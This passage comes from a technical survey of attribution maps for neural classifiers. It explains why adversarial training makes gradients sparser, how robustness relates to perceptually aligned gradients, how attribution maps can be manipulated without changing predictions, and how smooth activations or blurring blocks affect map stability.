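The kind of training matters a great deal here. In the thermometer example, every model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ makes the same predictions. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights always leads to $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$, so retraining gives the two inputs equal weight every time. A penalty on the sum of the *absolute* weights, which people use to make models sparse, is the same for (1, 0), (0, 1) and everything in between. Caraker and colleagues point out that the lasso, a linear method with this penalty, keeps one feature from a correlated group and drops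 the others, and that the choice can be arbitrary. Training for sparse attributions could therefore make them less stable between runs.

Caraker and colleagues list three ways to avoid their theorem's conclusion: uncorrelated features, a deterministic procedure that produces only one model, and a preference for certain features built into the training. The deterministic procedure makes the ranking repeatable but may leave the choice between the thermometers arbitrary. A built-in preference can make the choice meaningful, for example if one thermometer is more reliable, but then a person has decided part of the explanation in advance.

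Restricting the type of model may not be enough to make neural networks agree on which features matter. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make equivalent predictions. Given the same training data, models of the same type ranked features identically, while models of different types, such as trees and linear models, often disagreed. But neural networks also varied among themselves, which the paper's theory does not explain.

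The maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) each correctly describe the model they come from. They predict the same outputs as long as the thermometers agree. Their predictions differ only if one thermometer breaks, and then it matters which model is in use. Retraining a network to get a cleaner map may replace a model that depends on one thermometer with one that depends on the other, without any change in accuracy.

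## How adversarial training makes gradients sparser

Adversarial training is a defence against attacks on classifiers, and its objective does not mention attribution maps. Yet networks trained this way usually have gradients that concentrate on fewer pixels. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{for all } i} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

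For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximisation looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ the most without changing any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered image. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for a deep network, so the attack approximates it by taking one or more steps in a direction given by the loss gradient.

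### From an attack to a penalty

For small $\epsilon$, the loss near $x$ is roughly linear. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel $i$, then

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i$$

The attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ separately. The best choice is $+\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative, so each pixel adds $\epsilon|g_i|$. The worst-case loss is then approximately

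$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

Gong and colleagues show with this derivation that training against per-pixel attacks is approximately ordinary training with a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients. Such a penalty tends to produce zeros because it falls by the same amount when a derivative drops from 0.02 to 0.01 as when one drops from 1.01 to 1.00. A penalty on squares would fall by 0.0003 in the first case and 0.0201 in the second, so it would do little to remove small values.

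The approximation requires low curvature. Changing every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels by 0.01 moves the image a distance of $d = 3.9$. The error could then be as large as $7.5H$ by the previous section's bound, $Hd^2/2$, where $H$ is the most the loss gradient can change per unit of distance.

The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability of the correct class, this is the gradient of $P$ multiplied by $-1/P$, so the loss and the probability have equally sparse maps. The derivation does not cover the logit's map, which can change when the loss does not.

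### A sparser map of a different model

Suppose a linear model has two input features, and the second is always half the first. The weights (2, 0) and (1.6, 0.8) then give the same output, $2x_1$, for every input. They differ in how far an attack of size 0.1 can lower the output:

| Weights | Attack changes each feature by up to 0.1 | Attack moves the input a Euclidean distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
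| (2, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Training against per-pixel attacks therefore leads to (2, 0). Training against Euclidean attacks leads to (1.6, 0.8), as does ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights.

Replacing the ordinary model with the per-pixel one gives a sparser map because the new model no longer uses the second feature. Each map predicts its own model's responses exactly, so the sparser map is no more faithful than the ordinary model's map. It would be wrong as a description of the old model, because it predicts no change if the second feature alone rises by 1, while the old model's output would rise by 0.8.

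Which feature the model keeps depends on scale. If the second feature were twice the first instead of half, per-pixel training would keep the second. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, prove a related result for one-layer models such as logistic regression. With labels of 1 and −1, the loss on the attacked input is exactly

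$$g\Big(\epsilon\sum_i|w_i| - y\,(w\cdot x)\Big)$$

where $g$ is an increasing function. They define a feature's strength as the average of its value times the label, after centring. If a feature's strength is below $\epsilon$, a training step shrinks its weight on average. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a feature of strength 0.05 loses weight even though it carries some information about the class. The proof assumes that the feature is independent of the others within each class, and it describes single training steps instead of the final weights.

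Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for these models, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on unstable Integrated Gradients maps. Integrated Gradients can attribute the change in loss between an input and an altered version of it to individual features. The penalty is the largest sum of absolute scores that such an alteration can produce. Under the worst attack, every feature's change raises the loss, so all the scores have the same sign. Because the scores always sum to the change in loss, a property called completeness, their absolute values sum to the rise in loss.

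In deep networks, sparse gradients do not simply come from sparse weights. The table uses Integrated Gradients maps to compare adversarial training with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Each cell gives the rise in the Gini index, followed by the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Adversarial training | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase (emails), logistic regression | 0.17, 0.9 | 0.15, 0.1 |
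| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), convolutional network | 0.06, 4.7 | 0.008, 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.081, 0.6 | 0.022, 1.5 |

The weight penalty works nearly as well as adversarial training for logistic regression, whose gradient is proportional to its weights. In a deep network, each component of the gradient combines many weights, so it can be far from zero even if most weights are zero.

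### Choosing the penalty by choosing the attack

Gong and colleagues generalise the derivation by charging the attacker a cost $h(\delta)$. The attacker then maximises $\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) - h(\delta)$, which to first order equals $\mathcal{L}(x) + h^*(g)$, where

$$h^*(g) = \max_\delta\Big[\sum_i\delta_i g_i - h(\delta)\Big]$$

is called the convex conjugate of $h$. To get a particular penalty on the gradient, one works backwards to find the attack that produces it.

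| Attack | Resulting penalty on the gradient |
|---|---|
| Each pixel changes by at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ times the sum of absolute values |
| The whole change has a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length |
| The change to each patch has a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ times the sum of the patches' Euclidean lengths (group norm) |
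| Each pixel changes freely up to $\epsilon_1$, then at a cost of $(\lvert\delta_i\rvert-\epsilon_1)^2/4\epsilon_2$ | $\epsilon_1$ times the sum of absolute values plus $\epsilon_2$ times the sum of squares (elastic net) |

The group norm should produce maps in which whole patches are either zero or nonzero. For a patch of two pixels, gradients of (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a penalty of 5, so the norm doesn't favor concentrating the gradient on one pixel. With the sum of absolute values, the penalties would be 7 and 5. Gong and colleagues expected the elastic net's squared term to make the maps more stable. They also derived a weighted version for matching maps to where people look, which a later section covers.

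They tested these penalties on ImageNette by training an EfficientNet, a convolutional network, with single-step attacks. The table includes DiffROAR, which is the accuracy of new networks trained on the map's top-ranked pixels minus that of others trained on its bottom-ranked pixels.

| Training | Gini index (%) | Accuracy (%) | DiffROAR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.5 | 89.0 | 1.81 |
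| Sum of absolute values, strength 0.01 | 56.7 | 90.5 | 2.95 |
| Sum of absolute values, strength 0.05 | 62.0 | 84.1 | 2.12 |
| Sum of absolute values, strength 0.10 | 65.5 | 78.9 | 1.97 |
| Group norm, strength 0.10 | 50.1 | 86.8 | 2.57 |
| Group norm, strength 1.00 | 52.7 | 83.8 | 0.40 |
| Elastic net, strengths 0.01 and 0.05 | 57.4 | 87.7 | 3.24 |

The weakest penalty on absolute values made the maps sparser without lowering accuracy. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points, but this is only about two standard errors on a test set of 3,925 images, so the gain may be partly chance. Increasing the penalty's strength to 0.10 made the maps sparser still, but accuracy fell by more than 11 points and most of the gain in DiffROAR disappeared. The strong group norm gave sparser maps than ordinary training but a much lower DiffROAR.

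A map can become sparser, as measured by the Gini index, without changing its DiffROAR, because DiffROAR depends only on the order of the scores. For example, squaring the scores (1, 2, 3) gives (1, 4, 9), which are more concentrated but in the same order. DiffROAR can also be low for a map that correctly shows what its model uses, because it relies on retrained networks. In the linear example, it would be zero for the weights (2, 0), since a new model could use either feature equally well. A strong penalty probably creates many such cases, in which the network stops using pixels that a new one could still learn from.

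The previous section suggested that training for sparsity might make maps less stable between training runs. Gong and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks with different random seeds and about a tenth of the training images replaced. The top-ranked pixels of the two networks overlapped more with adversarial training than with ordinary training, with or without smoothing. The elastic net was the most stable, as they expected. Sparse linear models choose arbitrarily between features that are exact copies of one another. Such features are rare in photographs, which may be why this was not a bigger problem here.

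### Penalising the gradient directly

If an attack amounts to a penalty on the gradient, one could add that penalty to the loss instead of running the attack. Gong and colleagues tried this, but the maps remained unstructured, which they explained by the difficulty of optimising such an objective.

Another likely reason is that the penalty measures the slope only at the training image, while adversarial training uses the loss some distance away. Suppose the loss near an image is $0.1(1 - \cos 50x)$. At $x = 0$ the slope is zero, so the penalty is zero, but an attack of size 0.05 raises the loss by 0.18. Training against that attack would make the loss flatter around the image.

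However, the evidence against direct penalties consists of a few example maps, and other direct penalties have worked. For example, penalizing the gradient's size gave Srinivas and Fleuret some of their cleanest maps. Gong and colleagues found that more thorough attacks, with several steps instead of one, produced less sparse maps for the sum of absolute values but sparser maps for the elastic net.

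### A theorem for networks with one hidden layer

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the explanation from linear models to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They study classification into two classes, labelled 0 and 1, with the training objective

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \epsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon(f) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

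The second term is the average distance an attack can push the output in the wrong direction (up for class 0, down for class 1). The third term is weight decay. If the loss is the absolute difference between output and label, and outputs stay between 0 and 1, the first two terms add up to the loss on the attacked inputs, so the objective is adversarial training with weight decay. For other losses, it is a variant of adversarial training.

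The theorem describes what happens as the number of training examples $n$ and the number of hidden units $m$ grow while $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero. The ratio $\lambda/\epsilon$ must approach a positive constant $\alpha$, and $\epsilon$ must not shrink too fast. Setting $m = n$ and $\epsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$ meets these conditions. The trained networks then have a subsequence that converges to a function with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such functions, it is one that minimises

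$$\int \sum_i\Big|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\Big|\,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data. The first term is the penalty from the first-order derivation, averaged over the data. The second, the Barron semi-norm, measures how large the weights must be for a network of any width to represent $f$.

The proof assumes that training finds the best weights or comes very close. It also assumes that data can occur everywhere in some region of the input space, but photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays.

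The theorem's explanation is also incomplete, because the penalty only selects among functions tied for the lowest expected loss. With cross-entropy and data everywhere in the region, only one function achieves that loss, so in the limit the penalty does not affect which function is selected. Any sparsity must then come from training with a finite budget and finite data, which the limit does not describe.

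Lunk and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two-dimensional data in which labels inside a central square are random, so many functions perform equally well. The ordinary network's decision boundary zigzagged through the square. Adversarial training with per-pixel attacks made parts of the boundary run parallel to the axes, where only one component of the gradient is non-zero, while training with Euclidean attacks made the boundary roughly diagonal.

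They also tested deep networks, which the theorem does not cover. To measure sparsity, they used the Hoyer index, which for a map $v$ with $d$ scores is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert v\rVert_1/\lVert v\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

Here $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values and $\lVert v\rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length. The index is 1 for a map with a single non-zero score and 0 for a map whose scores all have the same non-zero magnitude. For example, it is 1 for the weights (2, 0) and 0.18 for (1.6, 0.8). Halving every score leaves the index unchanged, so shrinking a gradient uniformly does not make it sparser by this measure.

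For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the index rose with the budget for per-pixel attacks. Small budgets made gradients sparser and kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training. For one-hidden-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, the index was 0.12 with ordinary training, 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with the theorem's objective.

On CIFAR-10, training on Euclidean attacks also reduced the sum of the absolute gradients, but the Hoyer index hardly changed, and it fell at larger budgets. Weight decay alone had little effect. This is good evidence that sparsity comes from limiting the attack pixel by pixel rather than from robustness in general. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes a related finding, that attributions from networks trained on Euclidean attacks better emphasise important features, while those from per-pixel training better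 identify unimportant ones.

These gradients are sparse only in a loose sense, since most components were very small but very few were exactly zero. Lunk and colleagues also computed maps of a hummingbird photograph for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball". Adversarial training made these maps sparser and more structured too, so a clean map is not specific evidence for the predicted class.

### Why robust gradients resemble the image

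Networks trained against Euclidean attacks do not have sparser gradients, but their gradients still tend to show recognisable parts of the image. Sparsity therefore can't fully explain why robust networks have clearer maps.

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) gives an early account based on how closely the map aligns with the image. For a linear model $f(x) = w\cdot x$ that classifies by the sign of its output, the smallest Euclidean change to $x$ that flips the prediction has length $|w\cdot x|/\lVert w\rVert$. For images of a given length, this is greatest when the gradient $w$ points along the image, so a more robust model has a map that looks more like its input. This relationship is exact only for linear models, and in the paper's experiments it was stronger for networks that were closer to linear.

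Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start from the idea that real images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all pixel arrays. Moving along the manifold turns one plausible image into another, for example by changing the shape of a bird's wing. Moving off it produces something like random speckle. They call a model off-manifold robust if its output responds much less to the off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}}$ of random noise $u$ than to the noise as a whole. For very small noise, they prove that

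$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} = \frac{\lVert\nabla f_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$$

where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. A model that ignores speckle therefore has a gradient made up of plausible changes to the image.

The linear example shows how this differs from sparsity, because the sparser map fits the data's structure less well. The data lie on the line $x_2 = x_1/2$. The weights (1.6, 0.8) point along that line, so their ratio is 0. The weights (2, 0) are the sum of (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8), which is perpendicular to the line, so their ratio is 0.8/4, or 20%.

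Robustness training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that it reduces off-manifold sensitivity more because the classification loss depends only on images on the manifold. A model can become less sensitive off the manifold without increasing that loss, whereas becoming less sensitive along the manifold makes classes harder to tell apart. They prove that off-manifold robustness and on-manifold gradients occur together, but for deep networks they have only this informal argument that robustness training produces them.

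Their experiments support it. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, random noise or Euclidean attacks, and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. To judge the gradients, they measured their visual similarity to the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more typical. As robustness training became stronger, the networks passed through three regimes:

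- **Weak robustness.** The networks are accurate but still sensitive to off-manifold noise, and their gradients look noisy.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Off-manifold sensitivity has fallen, while on-manifold sensitivity and accuracy have changed little. The gradients are most similar to the diffusion model's.
- **Excessive robustness.** On-manifold sensitivity falls too. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradients become less similar again.

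Gong and colleagues' results for absolute values fit this pattern. At a strength of 0.01, accuracy held up and DiffROAR improved, while at 0.10 both fell. They did not measure off-manifold sensitivity, so the match is only suggestive. The Gini index kept rising even as accuracy and DiffROAR fell, so it is a poor guide to when to stop increasing the strength.

The similarity score compares a gradient with another model's estimate of what a typical image looks like, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Srinivas and colleagues also prove that an ideal classifier's gradient lies entirely on the signal, meaning the parts of the image that carry information about the class, and not on the distractor, meaning the parts that are independent of the class. On images of digits with an added letter "A" as the distractor, an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise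 on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, than an ordinary one.

Robust networks can still use shortcuts. If a hospital's mark on an X-ray is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, the mark counts as signal under this definition. An ideal classifier for those data would use the mark, and its gradient would highlight it.

### Whether the sparsity costs any faithfulness

Gong and colleagues present adversarial training as a way to make gradients sparser without losing fidelity. This is true of gradient fidelity, which is perfect for any raw gradient. It is an open question whether the adversarially trained model's map predicts that model's behaviour as well as the original model's map predicted the original model's behaviour.

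One experiment used artificial images in which the pixels that distinguished the classes were known. With the penalty on absolute values, the map highlighted 65% of those pixels, up from 44%, and 31% of the pixels it highlighted were correct, up from 16%. However, these scores measure how well the map matches the differences between the classes, which may not be what the network used. The ordinary network's map highlighted pixels that showed only where the object was. If the network was responding to those pixels, highlighting them was faithful.

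Bhusal and colleagues come closer to testing model behaviour. They used ROAD, the deletion test that fills in deleted pixels from their neighbours, on images that all their models classified correctly. The table shows the change from ordinary to adversarial training, before they added any smoothing to the network. Higher ROAD scores are better.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Gini index, raw gradient | ROAD, raw gradient | ROAD, Integrated Gradients |
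|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 → 79.9 | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 → 80.5 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 → 70.8 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the raw gradient became much sparser, but its ROAD score did not improve. On ImageNette, Integrated Gradients scored better although its maps were only slightly sparser. Sparsity is therefore a poor predictor of faithfulness in these results. The loss of accuracy also varies greatly between studies. Accuracy on ImageNette fell by more than 25 points here, while training with Gong and colleagues' weakest attack did not reduce accuracy. Adversarial training also made the maps less stable relative to changes in the output (see the next section).

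For text, robustness training has produced larger gains. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models with two penalties, one on the Euclidean length of the loss gradient and one on how much small changes to the word representations could alter the prediction. They also trained the model's attention to match its attributions. They rescaled sufficiency and comprehensiveness so that higher is better for both. The table shows the change from ordinary training for two of their datasets, including the scores for randomly ranked words.

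| Dataset | Ranking of words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | Random | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| | Gradient times input | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.26 → 0.43 |
| | DeepLIFT | 0.42 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0.52 |
| AmazPantry (product reviews) | Random | 0.25 → 0.55 | 0.20 → 0.15 |
| | Gradient times input | 0.28 → 0.54 | 0.25 → 0.16 |
| | DeepLIFT | 0.19 → 0.82 | 0.15 → 0.52 |

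On the film reviews, both methods improved much more than the random ranking did, so the maps became better at identifying the words that mattered. On the product reviews, the sufficiency of gradient times input nearly doubled, but the random ranking gained even more, evidently because the new model keeps its prediction when given only a few words, whichever words they are. DeepLIFT went from worse than random to far better than random, so the benefit depends heavily on the attribution method.

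Li and colleagues tested their two kinds of training separately on the film reviews. With the robustness penalties alone, DeepLIFT scored 0.64 for sufficiency and 0.44 for comprehensiveness. With the attention training alone, it scored 0.42 and 0.17, no better than with ordinary training, so most of the gain came from the robustness penalties. A penalty on the gradient's Euclidean length does not favour sparse gradients, so the improvement probably had little to do with sparsity. More likely, the model's output became closer to linear around each input, which made it easier to predict from any list of scores.

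## Building smoothness into the network

If a network's output is close to linear around an input, its gradient hardly changes when the input changes slightly. Adversarial training produces this indirectly. Researchers have also tried smoother activation functions, blurring inside the network, noisy training data, penalties on curvature and higher learning rates.

### How curvature limits changes in the map

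Take a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, where $H$ is an activation function. Its gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. If the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, the map changes by

$$\lVert\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\rVert = \big|H'(w\cdot x') - H'(w\cdot x)\big|\,\lVert w\rVert$$

The slope $H'$ can change by at most its own greatest rate of change, $\max|H''|$, times the change in $w\cdot x$. That change is at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$, so

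$$\lVert\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\rVert \le \max|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

Bhusal and colleagues derive this bound to explain why training affects the stability of attribution maps. It gives no guarantee for a ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. A common smooth replacement is the softplus function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big),$$

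which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is never more than $\beta/4$. With $w = (3, 4)$ and $\beta = 1$, moving the input by 0.1 changes the map by at most 0.625, while the map itself can be up to 5 long. With $\beta = 10$ the bound is 6.25, which is longer than the map and therefore useless.

For Integrated Gradients, Bhusal and colleagues derive a similar bound with an extra term that grows with the distance from the baseline. That growth comes from a loose step in the derivation. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the distance can be replaced by 1, and the bound no longer grows as the baseline gets farther away.

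A single layer is too simple to show the worst behaviour. Its gradient always points along $w$, so the scores grow and shrink together and their ranking never changes. In a deeper network, units with different weights switch on and off separately, so the map can change direction. The corresponding limit on the gradient's change uses the Hessian, the matrix of the output's second derivatives. Wang and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $d$ times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue in absolute value.

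### Attacks on the map

High curvature lets an attacker change the map without changing the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked the maps of 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network classified correctly. One attack lowered the scores of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third shifted the scores towards a chosen region. In one example the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above it.

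The maps were unstable even without a deliberate attack. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the raw gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, although Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack deliberately.

They trace part of the problem to the number of pixels. In the single-layer model, changing every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes $w\cdot x$ by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If the weights are equal and the length of $w$ is fixed, this sum grows with the square root of the number of features. The same change per pixel could therefore move the map seven times as far for a 224-by-224 image as for a 32-by-32 one. This fits their finding that maps for CIFAR-10 were more robust than maps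 for ImageNet.

In the single-layer model, the input change that moves the map most also moves the prediction most, so an attack on one would disturb the other. Deeper networks don't have this safeguard. Ghorbani and colleagues found that, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the direction that changed the map fastest tended to be close to perpendicular to the direction that changed the score fastest.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. Their attack searches for an altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$ that minimises

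$$\lVert h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the attribution map, $h^t$ is the target map and $g$ is the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second keeps the output where it was. Gradient descent on this objective needs the network's second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for ReLUs. They therefore ran the search on a softplus version of the network and then tested the image on the original.

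In one case, the new map displayed a sentence saying that it had been manipulated. The attack covered 100 images for each of six attribution methods, including Guided Backpropagation and LRP. No predicted class changed, and the network's output typically changed by about 0.001.

The two-ReLU function from the first section, $f = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, shows how this is possible. The output is 1.02 at both (1.01, 1) and (0.99, 1.02), but the gradient is (2, −1) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Both points lie on the same line of constant output, which has a corner between them. The gradient is perpendicular to this line, so it changes direction abruptly at the corner. For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that moving along a surface of constant output changes the gradient's direction by at most $\beta C$ times the distance travelled,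 provided the gradient does not become too short along the way. The constant $C$ depends on the weights.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that both maps are correct, since each gives the true gradient at its own input. They conclude that the fragility comes from the network and suggest training networks to be closer to linear. Such training would help a doctor who gets two very different maps for two nearly identical scans, whereas smoothing only the maps would hide the network's sensitivity.

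### Replacing the ReLUs after training or before it

Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed the maps without changing the trained weights. Their method, β-smoothing, replaces every ReLU with a softplus before computing the map. They found that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well. Lowering $\beta$ on a manipulated image brought back a map like the original. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but this worked much less well than attacking the unsmoothed map. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 gradient computations instead of one.

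For one ReLU unit, SmoothGrad and β-smoothing are equivalent when the noise is logistic, a distribution similar to a Gaussian. Averaging the unit's slope over this noise gives the probability that the noisy input is positive, which is exactly the slope of a softplus. The equivalence doesn't extend to deep networks, where β-smoothing changes every layer but SmoothGrad adds noise only to the input.

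With $\beta = 10$, the two-ReLU function has gradients of (1.05, −0.05) and (0.85, 0.15) at the two points above, so the map is far more stable. But the outputs are now 1.15 and 1.13 instead of 1.02. The map describes a substitute model, and in a deep network these small differences can build up from layer to layer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) tests such a substitute for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNette. Replacing the trained network's ReLUs with a smoother function reduced its accuracy from 77% to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes, though its maps were almost perfectly stable. A network of the same design trained with the smooth function from the start was 75% accurate.

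How much accuracy drops depends on the network. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 67% to 59% with the late replacement and to 63% with the early one. Transformers normally use smooth activations, so Mehrpanah and colleagues gave this one ReLUs for the comparison.

If the network trains with softplus, its weights adapt to the smooth function, and its map is the raw gradient of the model in use. In earlier work on the frequency content of maps, Mehrpanah and colleagues from the same group trained plain convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two image sizes of ImageNette, using ten random seeds for each. In all four settings, a smoother activation gave less grainy gradient maps on average. The table shows their measure of graininess, the expected frequency, for ImageNette, multiplied by 10,000.

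| Activation during training | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.202 | 0.196 |

The softplus network's raw gradient was less grainy than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map. Applying SmoothGrad to the softplus gradient removed little more grain, so the choice between raw and smoothed maps mattered much less for that network.

These were weak classifiers, however. To compare networks at similar accuracy, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once validation accuracy reached 80% on Fashion-MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNette. When they removed the limit and trained for about 200 epochs on ImageNette, smoother activations lowered accuracy, and the effect on graininess became less clear. Batch normalisation made the maps considerably grainier. In vision transformers trained on ImageNette, the smooth activation GELU gave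 slightly grainier maps than ReLU (0.248 against 0.239), the opposite of what the researchers' theory predicts.

### Blurring inside an adversarially trained network

Bhusal and colleagues kept the ReLU and smoothed the network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Their smoothing block takes the feature maps $A$ and computes

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big)$$

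where $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$ blurs each map with a fixed 3-by-3 Gaussian filter and $\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}$ is a learned mixture of the blurred maps. Because the block adds the result to the original $A$, fine detail can still get through. They placed one block near the start of the network, after the first convolutional or residual block.

They compared three training regimes: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the smoothing block. The table gives the results in that order, with map scores for the raw gradient. They averaged the map scores over 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly.

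| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9, 79.9, 80.3 | 90.9, 80.5, 80.8 | 96.3, 70.8, 66.6 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 9.5, 67.7, 66.8 | 4.8, 54.3, 53.9 | 1.6, 12.2, 13.5 |
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 |
| Output instability (lower is better) | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 |

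Adversarial training increased output instability on all three datasets. The smoothing block kept the maps about as sparse and reversed about two thirds of the increase on Fashion-MNIST, more on ImageNette, and almost none on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training still had the lowest instability, except possibly for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10. There, ordinary training scored 4.25, and Bhusal and colleagues report two different figures for the smoothed network, 4.36 and 4.16.

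Adversarial training did make maps more stable in another test. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images without changing the predictions, the maps of adversarially trained networks stayed more similar to the originals, and the smoothing block helped further. The two results can both be true because output instability is a ratio:

$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{\big\lVert\big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

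Here $\phi$ is the map, $z$ is the list of logits, $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The numerator divides the change in each pixel's score by its original score.

Adversarial training is meant to make the output change less. If it halves the change in the map but cuts the change in the logits to a quarter, the ratio of the two doubles even though the map is steadier. Sparse maps also have many scores near zero, and a score that moves from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change. The rise in output instability may therefore come partly from steadier logits and sparser maps, so it is weak evidence that adversarial training harms explanations.

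Bhusal and colleagues say that adding the smoothing block preserves faithfulness. On ROAD, the deletion test they used, it raised the raw gradient's score by 0.02 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNette. For Integrated Gradients, it lowered the score by 0.03 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.02 on ImageNette, and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

The loss of accuracy was much larger than any of these gains. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks during training could change each pixel by a tenth of its range, or about 25 brightness levels, which may explain the ten-point losses. On ImageNette the limit was only one level, yet accuracy fell by more than 25 points, and by another four with the smoothing block. The networks also gained little robustness. The comparison doesn't include a network with the smoothing block and ordinary training, so we can't tell whether the block would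 help by itself.

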